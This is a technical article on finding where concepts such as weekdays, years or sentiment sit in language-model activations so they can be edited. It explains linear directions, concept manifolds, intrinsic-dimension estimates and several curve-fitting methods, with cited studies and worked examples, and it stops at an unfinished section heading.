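# Locating a Concept in a Neural Network's Activations in Order to Edit It

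## What it means for a concept to occupy a region of activations

Concept editing is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. It aims to change or remove a single concept in a network, such as the sentiment of a film review or the day mentioned in a sentence, without changing the rest of the network's behaviour. Researchers look for where the concept appears among the numbers the network computes, then alter those numbers or the weights that produce them. Most of this work is on language models, but the same ideas apply to networks that handle images.

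A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then computes one such list, called an activation, for every token at every layer. The small version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 768 numbers in each activation, and Mistral 7B, a later open model, has 4,096.

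One can also treat 768 numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space with 768 axes. This is the layer's activation space, which many papers call latent space or representation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares directions in this space to sliders, with each input moving the activation far along some of them and hardly at all along others. Similar inputs give activations that lie close together, so it makes sense to ask where in the space a concept is.

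To read a concept from activations, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from an activation whether the concept is present. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and compare it with a threshold. Steering means changing an activation while the model runs in order to change the output. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post by the interpretability research company Goodfire, describes the usual method using truthfulness as an example. Researchers average the activations of several true statements and subtract the average for similar false ones. The difference is a steering vector, which they can add to other activations. Concept erasure alters activations or weights until no probe can read the concept from them, or until the model stops producing it.

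A successful probe shows that a concept can be read from an activation, but not that later layers use it to compute the output. Papers often conflate these two claims, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates. Only an intervention can support the claim about use.

### One concept, one direction

The simplest answer to the question of where a concept is takes the form of an arrow. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and the distance along that direction gives the concept's strength. The intuition comes from word vectors of the early 2010s, in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman". Lee and colleagues trace the present popularity of the term to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and co-authors at the AI company Anthropic, *Toy Models of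 Superposition*. In symbols, an activation x is a sum

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where each v is the fixed direction of one concept and each a is the amount of that concept in the input.

If an activation x is a weighted sum of concept directions v₁, v₂ and so on, editing is easy. Adding a multiple of v₁ to x strengthens concept 1, and subtracting the component of x along v₁ erases it. Neither step disturbs the other concepts if v₁ is perpendicular to their directions. A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. The superposition hypothesis is that networks use nearly perpendicular directions to store more concepts than they have dimensions. This causes some interference between concepts, which stays small as long as few of them are present in any one input.

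A good deal of evidence supports linear representations of particular concepts. The survey lists sentiment, grammatical number, political perspective, and the latitude and longitude of places, among others. Researchers also found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it made the model write about the bridge.

The results also depend on what one looks for. Neel Nanda and co-authors trained linear probes on a small model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes trained to tell black stones from white ones were 62 to 75 percent accurate, while probes trained to tell "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99 percent at the fourth of seven layers. The test data also matter. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75 percent of the analogies in one test and under 30 percent in a larger one.

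For this reason Lee and colleagues doubt that the hypothesis can be tested in its usual form. The strong version, that every concept is a direction, already has counterexamples. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, cannot be refuted by a counterexample, because one can always reply that the concept in question is not one of them. They propose stating the claim for one model, layer, concept and dataset at a time. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they count as the same. This is workable for editing, where the practical question is always whether one direction is enough for the concept being edited.

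### Region, concept manifold and natural-activation manifold

When one direction isn't enough to represent a concept, researchers use shapes instead, and they tend to call all of them "the manifold". A manifold is a shape that looks flat from close up, as the surface of the Earth does. Researchers use the word for at least three different objects, and different edits depend on different ones.

A *concept region* is the set of activations that a layer produces for inputs in which the concept is present. The region for "horse" contains the activations of all inputs with a horse in them. Those inputs also contain other things, such as snow, riders and the colour brown, so the region overlaps with those of other concepts, which is a reason to measure the overlap before editing. Edits that concern whether a concept is present or absent rely on its region. Erasing "horse" means moving activations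 out of the region, and the steering vector for truthfulness is the vector from the centroid (the average) of one region to the centroid of another. Using a linear probe means guessing that a flat boundary separates the region from the rest of the space.

A *concept manifold* is the curve or surface that activations trace as a concept's value changes while the rest of the input stays the same or averages out. Days of the week, years and hues are the standard examples of concepts that take values. Edits that replace one value with another, such as Monday with Thursday, rely on the concept manifold. Manifold steering moves the activation along it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues at Goodfire report that the geometry inside a model closely matches the geometry of its behaviour.

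Researchers assume that the activations of all ordinary inputs, whatever their subject, lie near a thin, lower-dimensional set called the *natural-activation manifold*, and that most of activation space is empty. Goodfire trained a small network to predict the next image of a car driving in a valley. When its researchers moved an activation in a straight line from one car position to another, the path crossed "voids" where the predicted image turned to garbage. Some paths ran into the activation of a third position, and the car jumped there. These images differ in little except the car's position, so the concept manifold for position and the natural-activation manifold nearly coincide. In a language model, the natural-activation manifold is much larger than the manifold for a single concept. Every edit meant to keep the output fluent relies on the natural-activation manifold to some degree,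 and some erasure methods make closeness to it an explicit constraint.

### Why the days of the week need more than a line

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) present the best-known evidence against the view that each concept has a single direction in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They found that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B the seven days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do the twelve months.

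No single axis puts the days of the week in their cyclic order. Suppose the days are numbered from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and day α lies on the circle at (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). Tuesday and Sunday then have the same first coordinate, because both are one step from Monday. Tilting the axis a little separates them, but then days that are not neighbours in the week end up side by side.

Steering works less well, because "two days later" is a rotation by 4π/7. The arrows from Monday to Wednesday and from Thursday to Saturday point in different directions, so no fixed vector works for every starting day. Averaging the seven arrows, as in the standard recipe for a steering vector, gives exactly zero.

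A sceptic could still say that a circle is two one-dimensional concepts that happen to appear together. Engels and colleagues therefore define when a multi-dimensional feature (their word for what a concept contributes to the activation) really is one thing. A feature f assigns a vector of d numbers to each input on which it is active. It is *reducible* if some rotation and shift of the axes splits that vector into two parts, a and b, whose joint distribution p(a, b) takes either of these forms:

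- The parts are independent: p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude of place names are roughly like this.
- The distribution is a mixture: p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b), where the two terms never overlap. For a share w of the inputs b sits at zero, which is what δ(b) expresses, and only a varies. Dog breeds that each have an axis of their own are an example.

A feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift can split its coordinates into independent groups or place a positive fraction of its points in a lower-dimensional space. A full circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates are dependent under any rotation, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, and no straight line contains more than two of its points.

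Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use graded versions. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, and it is zero if the feature splits into independent parts. The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. The researchers ranked 1,000 candidate groups in GPT-2 on a score that combines the two indices, and the weekdays came 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th, and the months 28th.

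Engels and colleagues also checked whether activations can fall between the corners of the heptagon formed by the days of the week. In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" landed on the Sunday side of Monday and "very late on Monday" on the Tuesday side. Seven isolated points would not give that result, so it is reasonable to call the shape a curve. However, the definition is purely statistical and would count a circle that the model does not use, so they ran separate interventions to test whether the model computes with this one. They also report that they found few interpretable features of this kind and do not know why.

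### Whether a flat subspace is enough

Defenders of the linear view can fairly reply that the weekday circle lies in a flat plane. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah writes that the earlier definition had mixed up two ideas, that concepts are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. He cares about linear behaviour, by which he means that concepts combine by addition and that a concept grows more intense as its vector gets longer. A circle can satisfy both conditions. Each day has its own ray from the origin, with a fixed meaning, and moving from one day to another changes only the angle. Engels and colleagues saw something close to this in GPT-2, where distance from the centre behaved like an intensity and the structure looked more like a cone than a ring. They accept the point and say that their circles are "linear" in that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

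Olah's version explains why probes and steering vectors so often work on concepts that are not one-dimensional. Someone who wants to detect or insert "Tuesday" needs only Tuesday's ray. The version can also be refuted by counterexample. Lee and colleagues cite a recurrent network, an older type of language model, that stores the position of tokens in concentric layers. A longer vector in that network would mean a different position, which breaks the rule that a longer vector means a stronger concept.

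If a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle, whether it is enough to know the plane containing that circle depends on the edit. To erase weekdays from an activation, one can delete its component in the plane without knowing about the circle, though this may also delete anything else that overlaps with the plane. Changing Monday to Thursday requires more information. Most points in the plane, including the circle's centre, represent no day, and a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre.

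### Why a concept should form a curve at all

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a theory of where the curves come from. It treats a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between every two of them. The years 1900 to 1999 form one, with |x − y| as the distance, and the hues of the colour wheel form another, with distance measured the shorter way round. An activation is a sum over the features present, each contributing a strength times a unit vector. The theory differs from the older hypothesis only in allowing this unit vector to change with the feature's value.

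The first assumption is that values and unit vectors correspond one to one and continuously, so that a small change in value makes a small change in direction. If the set of values is also closed and bounded, then by a standard theorem in topology, the set of vectors has the same shape up to stretching and bending. For example, a span of years must form a curve that never crosses itself, and a yearly cycle must form a loop. For seven separate weekdays, the assumption implies only that there are seven distinct points, which could be in any arrangement. Explaining their order around the circle requires another assumption, about distance.

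The theory also suggests why these curves bend through more dimensions than they seem to need. Much of what one layer does with another's output is linear. If the years lay on a simple arc, a linear readout could recover the year z and not much more. For linear readouts to recover every polynomial in z up to order p, the curve has to wind through p + 2 dimensions. Consistent with this, Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, found that linear readouts in layer 16 of Llama 2-7b can approximately separate the decades in which songs, films and books came out, which would be impossible if the years lay on a straight line. When Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral's weekdays and months in three dimensions, the apparent circles also wove up and down through the third, so the flat plane in the previous argument is an approximation.

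Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, enters with the second assumption. Suppose that for nearby values the similarity depends only on the distance d between them, as some smooth function g(d²) that decreases at zero. Two unit vectors with similarity c lie √(2 − 2c) apart. Identical values have similarity 1, so for small d the similarity is about 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is negative, and the vectors lie about √(−2g′(0))·d apart. Now cut a path along the curve into tiny steps and add them up. The result is their main theorem:

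length of the path on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length of the path in the concept

Distance along the curve is therefore proportional to distance in the concept, whereas straight-line distance through activation space is proportional only for nearby points. Editing the activation in equal steps along the curve should then change the concept's value by equal amounts, which is not true of equal steps along a chord.

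Modell and colleagues tested the theory on three concepts. They used text embeddings (vectors that an OpenAI model returns for a piece of text) for colours and dates of the year, and activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small for the years of the twentieth century. They estimated distance along each manifold by linking every point to its nearest neighbours and taking the shortest route through the links.

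The years came out in almost perfect order, with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart than the calendar would put them. Modell and colleagues then switched to a logarithmic scale that counts back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, and got a correlation of 0.99 between distance on the curve and distance between years on that scale. They adopted the scale after the plain one had failed, so the correlation shows a good fit to these data but is hardly a successful prediction. Dates reached 0.97 on the ordinary yearly cycle, while the support from colours was weak.

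Colours and dates fitted only after projection onto a few dimensions, and the discarded dimensions often had clear structure of their own. The neighbour method is also fragile, because one false link can create a shortcut across the curve, and links often had to be pruned by hand. The evidence for ordered curves is solid in these cases, but the evidence that length along the curve is meaningful comes from very few concepts.

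### Tests of the manifold hypothesis on token embeddings

*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) seems to contradict all of this. Before its first layer, a language model looks up each token in an input table that holds one vector per token, regardless of context. For four models, Robinson and colleagues tested whether the table's vectors could together lie on a smooth manifold without sharp curvature.

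The test counts how many points lie within a given radius of a chosen point. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius takes in four times as many points, and in three dimensions eight times as many. The slope of the count against the radius on logarithmic axes therefore gives the local dimension. Around a point on a manifold, the slope should stay constant over short distances, so the test rejects a manifold if the slope changes significantly. A second test checks for a looser structure called a fiber bundle, which is like a cable that looks three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional from further away. In a fiber bundle, the slope may fall as the radius grows but may never rise.

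| Model | Tokens | Rejections of a manifold | Rejections of a fiber bundle (small radius / large radius) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 |

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis at about one token in a thousand, and many of these are word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word. These few rejections are enough to rule out a manifold, because a manifold has to be smooth everywhere. Failing to reject at the other tokens is not evidence for one. The estimated dimension also varies widely from token to token. In Mistral 7B, the middle half of the small-radius estimates runs from 9 to 220, which no single manifold could produce. The main weakness is that the test is valid only over a limited distance, which Robinson and colleagues set by inspecting plots for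 a sample of tokens. If they set it too high, some rejections may reflect strong curvature rather than a true break.

This evidence concerns only one of the three objects, the natural-activation manifold, and only at the input. It doesn't count against concept manifolds, because a smooth curve of years can lie within a set that is not a manifold, just as two crossing roads are each smooth curves but don't form a manifold together. The tests also didn't cover the deeper layers, where most editing takes place and where each activation reflects the surrounding text. Robinson and colleagues do prove that, under certain conditions on dimension and length of output, almost any transformer (the standard design of language models) will carry the irregularities through to its output. They estimate that Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B meet those conditions. But the theorem covers almost all transformers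 rather than every one, so training could have produced an exception.

The natural-activation manifold is therefore the least well supported of the three. Methods that approximate it by its tangent space, a flat patch around each activation, may work at most points but fail at irregular ones, where no single flat patch fits.

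## Fitting a region or curve from labelled examples

To fit a region or a curve, researchers run a network on inputs whose concept value they know, record one activation per input, and look for a shape that matches the recorded points. The result depends on where in the network they record and on what else varies between inputs.

### Choosing a layer and a token

Modell gave the 32-layer Llama 2 7B the titles of songs, films and books, and looked for the release year in the activation at each title's last token. Linear readouts recovered functions of the year increasingly well through the first half of the layers, and about equally well after that. Edits to the same activations worked best at layers 8 and 14, lost most of their effect after layer 15, and had none from layer 20 onwards, probably because information about the year had already reached later tokens. A curve fitted at layer 25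 would therefore describe a real representation of the year, but editing it at that token would have no effect.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) worked at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, another 32-layer model. They wanted a layer late enough for the model to have finished computing its answer. A late layer works because they record the activation at the last token of the prompt, which the model uses directly to predict the next word.

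When fitting a curve, the choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, wrote prompts that give the birthdays of three people and end in an unfinished sentence about one of them. In Llama 3.2 3B, the activations at the last token of the birthday form a circle. At the last token of the prompt, they form a circle if the model has to name the oldest person, but separate clusters if it has to name the one born in summer. A curve fitted at the birthday could therefore be the wrong shape for an edit at the end of the prompt.

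The last token of an expression can also be the wrong one to use. The models split 19:37 into "19", a colon and "37", so the last token holds the minutes, although the hour is usually enough to answer a question about who did something last. When Tiblias and colleagues disturbed the activations at that token, accuracy fell less than in their other tasks.

### Choosing the examples

A flat boundary can separate 400 points in 4,096 dimensions however they are labelled, even at random, unless the points line up in some special way. A perfect fit to the training examples is therefore no evidence that the network represents the concept. Researchers have to test the fit on held-out examples, repeat it with shuffled labels, or reduce the number of dimensions first.

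Studies vary widely in how many examples they use. Wurgaft and colleagues used 49 prompts to fit the weekdays, Tiblias and colleagues used at most 500 activations per task, and Modell trained on about 14,750 titles. Modell estimates that a method as flexible as his may need tens of thousands of examples for the largest current models, whose activations have more dimensions.

Prompts can follow a fixed template in which only the concept word changes, or they can vary the way ordinary text does. Tiblias and colleagues compared data sets by how similar their texts were, using a score that is 1 for identical texts. The average score was 0.96 for pairs of prompts from the weekday experiments of Engels and colleagues, and 0.80 to 0.85 for pairs from Tiblias and colleagues' own data.

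Prompts built from one template differ in little besides the concept, so a few dozen can give a clean curve, but the curve may be an artifact of the template. Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama which day comes k days after a given day, for every starting day and every k from one to seven, and averaged the activations by correct answer. Each answer then has seven prompts, one for each starting day, so any separate contribution of the starting day averages out. They used the same range of k for months, where a separate contribution of the starting month would not average out. The prompts whose answer is August start from January to July, and those whose answer is September start from February to August. Neighbouring answers share six of their seven starting months, so their averages could lie close together, and form a ring, even if the activations held only the starting month.

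Varied prompts avoid this problem but create another, because release years correlate with genre, medium and style, and a curve fitted to real titles may partly trace those. Modell's derivation assumes that the concept's value is statistically independent of everything else in the input, which is very unlikely to be true of songs and their release dates.

### Intrinsic dimension and the TwoNN estimate

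Before fitting a curve or surface, it helps to know the activations' intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which they vary locally. The TwoNN ("two nearest neighbours") method estimates this using only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂.

Suppose that around some point the data spread evenly in d dimensions. Draw a ball around the point that just reaches the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere inside. The chance that it lies within a distance r₂/m of the centre equals the share of the ball's volume within that distance, which is m⁻ᵈ. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ therefore exceeds m with probability m⁻ᵈ, and it follows that the natural logarithm of μ has an average of 1/d. Turning this around gives the estimate:

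d = 1 / (average of ln μ)

In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so the two neighbours tend to be almost equally far away and the ratios stay close to 1.

| Point | r₁ | r₂ | μ | ln μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.182 |
| C | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| D | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.693 |
| E | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.099 |

The logarithms average 0.495, which gives an estimated dimension of 1/0.495, or about 2.0, so the points seem to lie on a surface. Without point E, the average drops to 0.344 and the estimate rises to 2.9. Five points are far too few for a reliable estimate, because the relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of points, which is 45 percent for five points and between 4 and 5 percent for 500.

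TwoNN uses only the smallest distances in the data, so its estimate is sensitive to small-scale effects. Random noise spreads in all directions and raises the estimate, while near-duplicate prompts make r₁ tiny and lower it. TwoNN is also unsuitable for centroids. If seven weekday centroids sit at equal distances around a circle, each has two equally near neighbours, so every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the estimated dimension is infinite.

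An estimate of intrinsic dimension from individual activations has a different limitation, because it counts every direction in which the inputs vary. For sentences that mention a year, the estimate includes variation in topic and wording, so it gives the dimension of the concept's region rather than the single dimension of the curve of years. It also doesn't measure how many dimensions of activation space the shape spans. A curve that winds through ten dimensions still has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but an edit along the curve has to work in all ten.

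### Centroid and covariance ellipsoid

The simplest region needs only examples in which the concept is present. One takes the centroid μ of their activations (the same letter, but here a vector) and describes their spread by the covariance matrix Σ, which is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ. The region is then an ellipsoid, the set of activations x for which

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ c

The left-hand side is a squared distance measured in standard deviations. If the examples have a standard deviation of 3 along one axis and 1 along another, a point 3 units from the centre is one standard deviation away if it lies along the first axis and three if it lies along the second. One usually sets c so that the ellipsoid contains a fixed share of the examples, such as 95 percent.

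Two hundred examples vary in at most 199 independent directions around their mean. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, their covariance matrix Σ has no inverse, so one has to reduce the number of dimensions first or add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ.

Fitting an ellipsoid assumes that the examples form a single cluster, with the most typical ones near its centre. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, their centroid is the centre of the circle and their variance is ½ along each axis of the plane. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the centroid is then 2 for every day and 0 for the centre, so the centre counts as the most typical point even though no day lies there. A test on held-out examples can miss this error, because nearly all of them will fall inside the ellipsoid. Detecting it requires checking the middle, either by looking for unrelated activations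 inside the ellipsoid or by measuring how far the centroid is from the nearest real example.

### Concept activation regions

A concept may also fall into several clusters. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of an image classifier that tells tigers, lions, cows and zebras apart. Its last layers need to separate the four animals, but they need not put the striped ones, tigers and zebras, on the same side of a flat boundary. The standard method at the time, the concept activation vector, assumes that such a boundary exists, because the vector is the direction perpendicular to it.

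Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with a measure of closeness called a kernel. Their experiments use the radial basis function κ(h, h′) = exp(−γ‖h − h′‖²), which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 with distance, faster if γ is large. The density of a concept at an activation h is

ρ(h) = average closeness to examples with the concept − average closeness to examples without it

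In this example, a zebra is at (0, 0), a tiger at (4, 4), a lion at (4, 0) and a cow at (0, 4). The striped animals are at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate them from the plain ones. With γ = 0.25, the point (1, 0) has a closeness of 0.779 to the zebra, 0.002 to the tiger, 0.105 to the lion and 0.014 to the cow. Its average closeness is 0.390 to the striped animals and 0.060 to the plain ones. The density is the difference, 0.33, which is positive, so the point belongs with the striped animals.

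Computing this density requires comparing h with every example. To reduce the computation, Crabbé and van der Schaar train a support vector classifier, which keeps only a weighted subset of the examples, mostly those near the boundary. The concept's region is the set of activations that the classifier labels as having the concept. The method requires examples with and without the concept, and it assumes only that nearby activations usually have the same label.

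For each concept, the kernel classifier was trained on 200 examples with the concept and 200 without it, then tested on 100 held-out examples, half of them with the concept. The networks recognised handwritten digits, abnormal heartbeats and 200 species of bird, and the concepts were properties such as whether a digit contains a loop or what colour a bird's wing is. The kernel classifier was clearly more accurate than a linear one, especially in the deeper layers. Those layers have fewer dimensions in these networks, so a flat boundary is less likely to separate a few hundred points by luck.

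Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared, for each class, the share of images that fall in a concept's region with the share that human annotators had marked with the concept. The correlation was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for the corresponding score from concept activation vectors. The comparison favours the new score by design, because the older score measures a concept's influence on the output, based on how often a small step along the concept's direction would raise the probability of the class. It was never an estimate of how often the concept is present.

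A bad fit has held-out accuracy near 50 percent or no better than with shuffled labels. The latter happened for some bird concepts in two of the earlier layers. If γ is too large, the region breaks into small islands around the training examples, with perfect accuracy on those examples and poor accuracy elsewhere. The density is also close to zero far from all examples, whatever the concept. At (20, 20) in the animal example, all four closeness values are almost zero. The classifier's output is therefore meaningless for an activation that an edit has pushed far from the examples.

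### Splines through centroids

A kernel region doesn't supply a path from Monday to Thursday. Wurgaft and colleagues build one from cubic splines. A cubic spline is a chain of cubic polynomials joined so that height, slope and curvature agree at every join. They fit it in four steps:

1. Reduce the activations to 64 dimensions by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
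2. Average the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer, which gives one centroid per value of the concept.
3. Give each centroid a position u along the curve. For letters and ages, u is simply the rank. For weekdays and months, it is the angle of the centroid in the plane of the first two principal components.
4. Fit each of the 64 coordinates as a cubic spline in u. The curve for weekdays or months has to close smoothly on itself, while the curve for letters or ages has two free ends with zero curvature.

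The labels are the correct answers and, for letters and ages, the order of those answers. The researcher has to assume that a smooth curve runs through the centroids and decide in advance whether it is open or closed.

The reduction to 64 dimensions discards nothing for weekdays, because the 49 weekday prompts vary in at most 48 directions. It matters for months, which have 84 prompts, and for ages, which have 909.

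The curve passes through every centroid, so the error at the centroids is always zero and doesn't measure the quality of the fit. One way to test the fit is to leave out Wednesday, fit the curve through the other six days, and measure how far it passes from Wednesday's centroid. Another sign of a poor fit is that the curve visits the days in the wrong order. If something other than the weekday dominates the first two principal components, the angles may sort the days incorrectly, and the spline will still pass through all of them but will zigzag.

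Wurgaft and colleagues assessed their curves by comparing them with the model's answers. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities that Llama gave to the possible answers, took square roots, and fitted a second spline through the results. Taking square roots makes the straight-line distance between two sets of probabilities proportional to their Hellinger distance, a standard statistical measure. They correlated distances between pairs of points on the activation curve with distances between the corresponding pairs on the answer curve.

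| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The results are better for the curve in all four tasks, but for letters and ages much of the agreement follows from how distance is measured. Distance along an open curve is the sum of the steps from one value to the next. Both curves visit the 91 ages in the same order, so on each curve the distance from 10 to 90 is the sum of 80 steps, and the distance from 10 to 12 is the sum of two. These distances would correlate strongly even if the lengths of individual steps on the two curves were only weakly related. This can raise the correlation less for weekdays and months, because they lie on loops, where no distance exceeds half the loop's length. Steering supports the curve more directly,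 since moving an activation along these curves changed the answers in a more orderly way than moving it in a straight line.

For a concept with two coordinates, the equivalent of a cubic spline is a thin plate spline, named after a metal sheet that bends as little as possible while passing through a set of fixed points. It minimises the bending energy, which is the integral of the squared second derivatives. The solution is a flat sheet plus one bump for each fixed point, whose height at distance r from that point is proportional to r² log r. Wurgaft and colleagues used it on an artificial task that placed common nouns such as "film" and "rain" on a 5 × 5 grid or on a cylinder of 9 × 9 points. The prompt was a random walk of 2,048 words between neighbours, from which the model could infer the layout. To close the surface around the cylinder, they added a copy of every fixed point one full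 turn ahead and one full turn behind.

Fitting a thin plate spline requires the coordinates of every centroid, which Wurgaft and colleagues took from the layout they had designed. They acknowledge that their methods depend on knowing how a concept's values relate to each other. Nobody knows this for concepts such as sycophancy or irony.

### Comparing circles, lines and clusters

A spline will run through centroids in whatever order it receives them, so it can't tell us whether a circle is a better description than a line. Supervised multi-dimensional scaling, the method of Tiblias and colleagues, treats this as a competition between shapes. It needs a number or category for every example, which they scale to run from 0 to 1, and a list of candidate shapes. A formula for the distance between two labels defines each shape. With δ for the difference between the labels, some of the candidates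 are:

- a line: δ
- a semicircle: 2 sin(πδ/2)
- a circle: 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ))
- clusters: 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones

If 1 January is 0 and 31 December is 1, the two dates are 1 apart on the line, 2 apart on the semicircle and 0 apart on the circle. Another shape, the logarithmic line, is for quantities whose ratios matter more than their differences.

For each shape, Tiblias and colleagues first compute where the examples would lie if the shape were exactly right. Classical multi-dimensional scaling, an old statistical method, does this by turning a table of distances into coordinates. They then use regression to find the linear map W, from activations to three dimensions, that comes closest to those ideal positions. On held-out examples, they measure the mismatch, called stress:

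S = Σ (distance between Wxᵢ and Wxⱼ − ideal distance)² / Σ (ideal distance)²

They report −log S, so a higher score means a better fit. The table shows their scores for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B.

| What the question is about | Line | Logarithmic line | Semicircle | Circle | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which date comes first | 1.85 | 1.23 | 2.15 | 2.27 | 0.46 |
| Season of a date | 6.31 | 6.23 | 6.55 | 6.52 | 6.85 |
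| Warm or cold month | 6.31 | 6.31 | 6.31 | 0.00 | 6.31 |
| Order of historical events | 1.81 | 1.74 | 1.99 | 1.71 | 0.58 |
| How often something happens | 1.81 | 3.57 | 1.83 | 1.78 | 1.12 |
| Time of day | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.21 | 0.89 |

The best-fitting shapes make sense for the concepts they represent. Dates form a circle, seasons form clusters, and events of the twentieth century form an open arc. The same shapes usually fit best in models from three developers and in Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. For cities around the world, Tiblias and colleagues compared a plane, a cylinder, a sphere and distances along the Earth's surface, and the sphere fit best in all three models they tried.

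Many of the margins are small, though. For dates, a semicircle does nearly as well as a circle. Ten-fold cross-validation, repeated five times, couldn't separate the leading shapes, so Tiblias and colleagues resampled their data 500 times and found that the best shape was significantly better in every task but one. The ranking is stable for this data set, but another set of prompts could change it, because resampling more often makes the average score more precise without adding new prompts.

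The exception is warm and cold months, a concept with only two labels. Two clusters fit any shape that keeps them apart, so every shape scores the same except the circle, where labels 0 and 1 are the same point. Tiblias and colleagues recommend simpler probes for such concepts. The logarithmic line fit frequencies best, but that result is also open to doubt because the intervals they chose, from days to years, were spaced roughly logarithmically.

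Shuffling the labels helps test whether a winning shape is real. For seasons in the same Llama model, the score fell from 5.5 to 1.0 when Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels. (The unshuffled score differs from the table's because they used a different split of the data.) For time of day, it fell only from 1.21 to 0.99 in Llama and from 1.04 to 0.98 in Qwen2.5 3B. A circle is the winning shape for time of day, but it fits the true labels hardly better than shuffled ones. One explanation they offer is that these prompts contain two times, which may interfere with each other. A winning shape is therefore weak evidence without its absolute score and its shuffled control. The method also can't find a shape that isn't on the list.

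### The Manifold Probe

Modell's Manifold Probe doesn't require a list of shapes. An ordinary linear probe for release years fits a weighted sum of the activation's numbers to the year z. The Manifold Probe fits the weighted sum and the target together, which finds functions of the year, such as "distance from 1985" or "is it the 1970s?", that a linear probe can read from the activation. If the curve of years bends through several dimensions, there will be several such functions, and together they describe its shape.

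The probe assumes that an activation is a sum, x = φ(z) + everything else, where φ(z) is the point on the curve for the value z. It finds the first function f, together with readout weights w and a constant b, by minimising

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz

The first term is the prediction error. The second discourages large weights, and the third discourages functions that wiggle. The function must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise f = 0 and w = 0 would be a perfect solution. Each later function solves the same problem but must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. In practice one can hold f fixed and find the best weights, then hold the weights fixed, find the best smooth f, rescale it, and repeat. Modell shows that under mild conditions this arrives at the best solution overall.

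Reading a function and changing it require different directions, so the probe has a second stage. Suppose x = f·(1, 0) + g·(1, 1), where g is an unrelated concept. The weights (1, −1) read f perfectly, since they cancel g. But adding (1, −1) to the activation raises f by 2 and lowers g by 1. The direction that changes f alone is (1, 0), and one finds it by regressing the activation on f. The probe does this for every function fₖ to get a direction uₖ, and the fitted curve is

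φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

This method needs a numerical label for every example and assumes φ is smooth. A low R² on held-out data indicates a bad fit, where R² is the share of a function's variance that the readout predicts. Modell keeps adding functions until R² stays below zero, meaning the readout predicts worse than guessing the average.

### Time and space in Llama 2 7B

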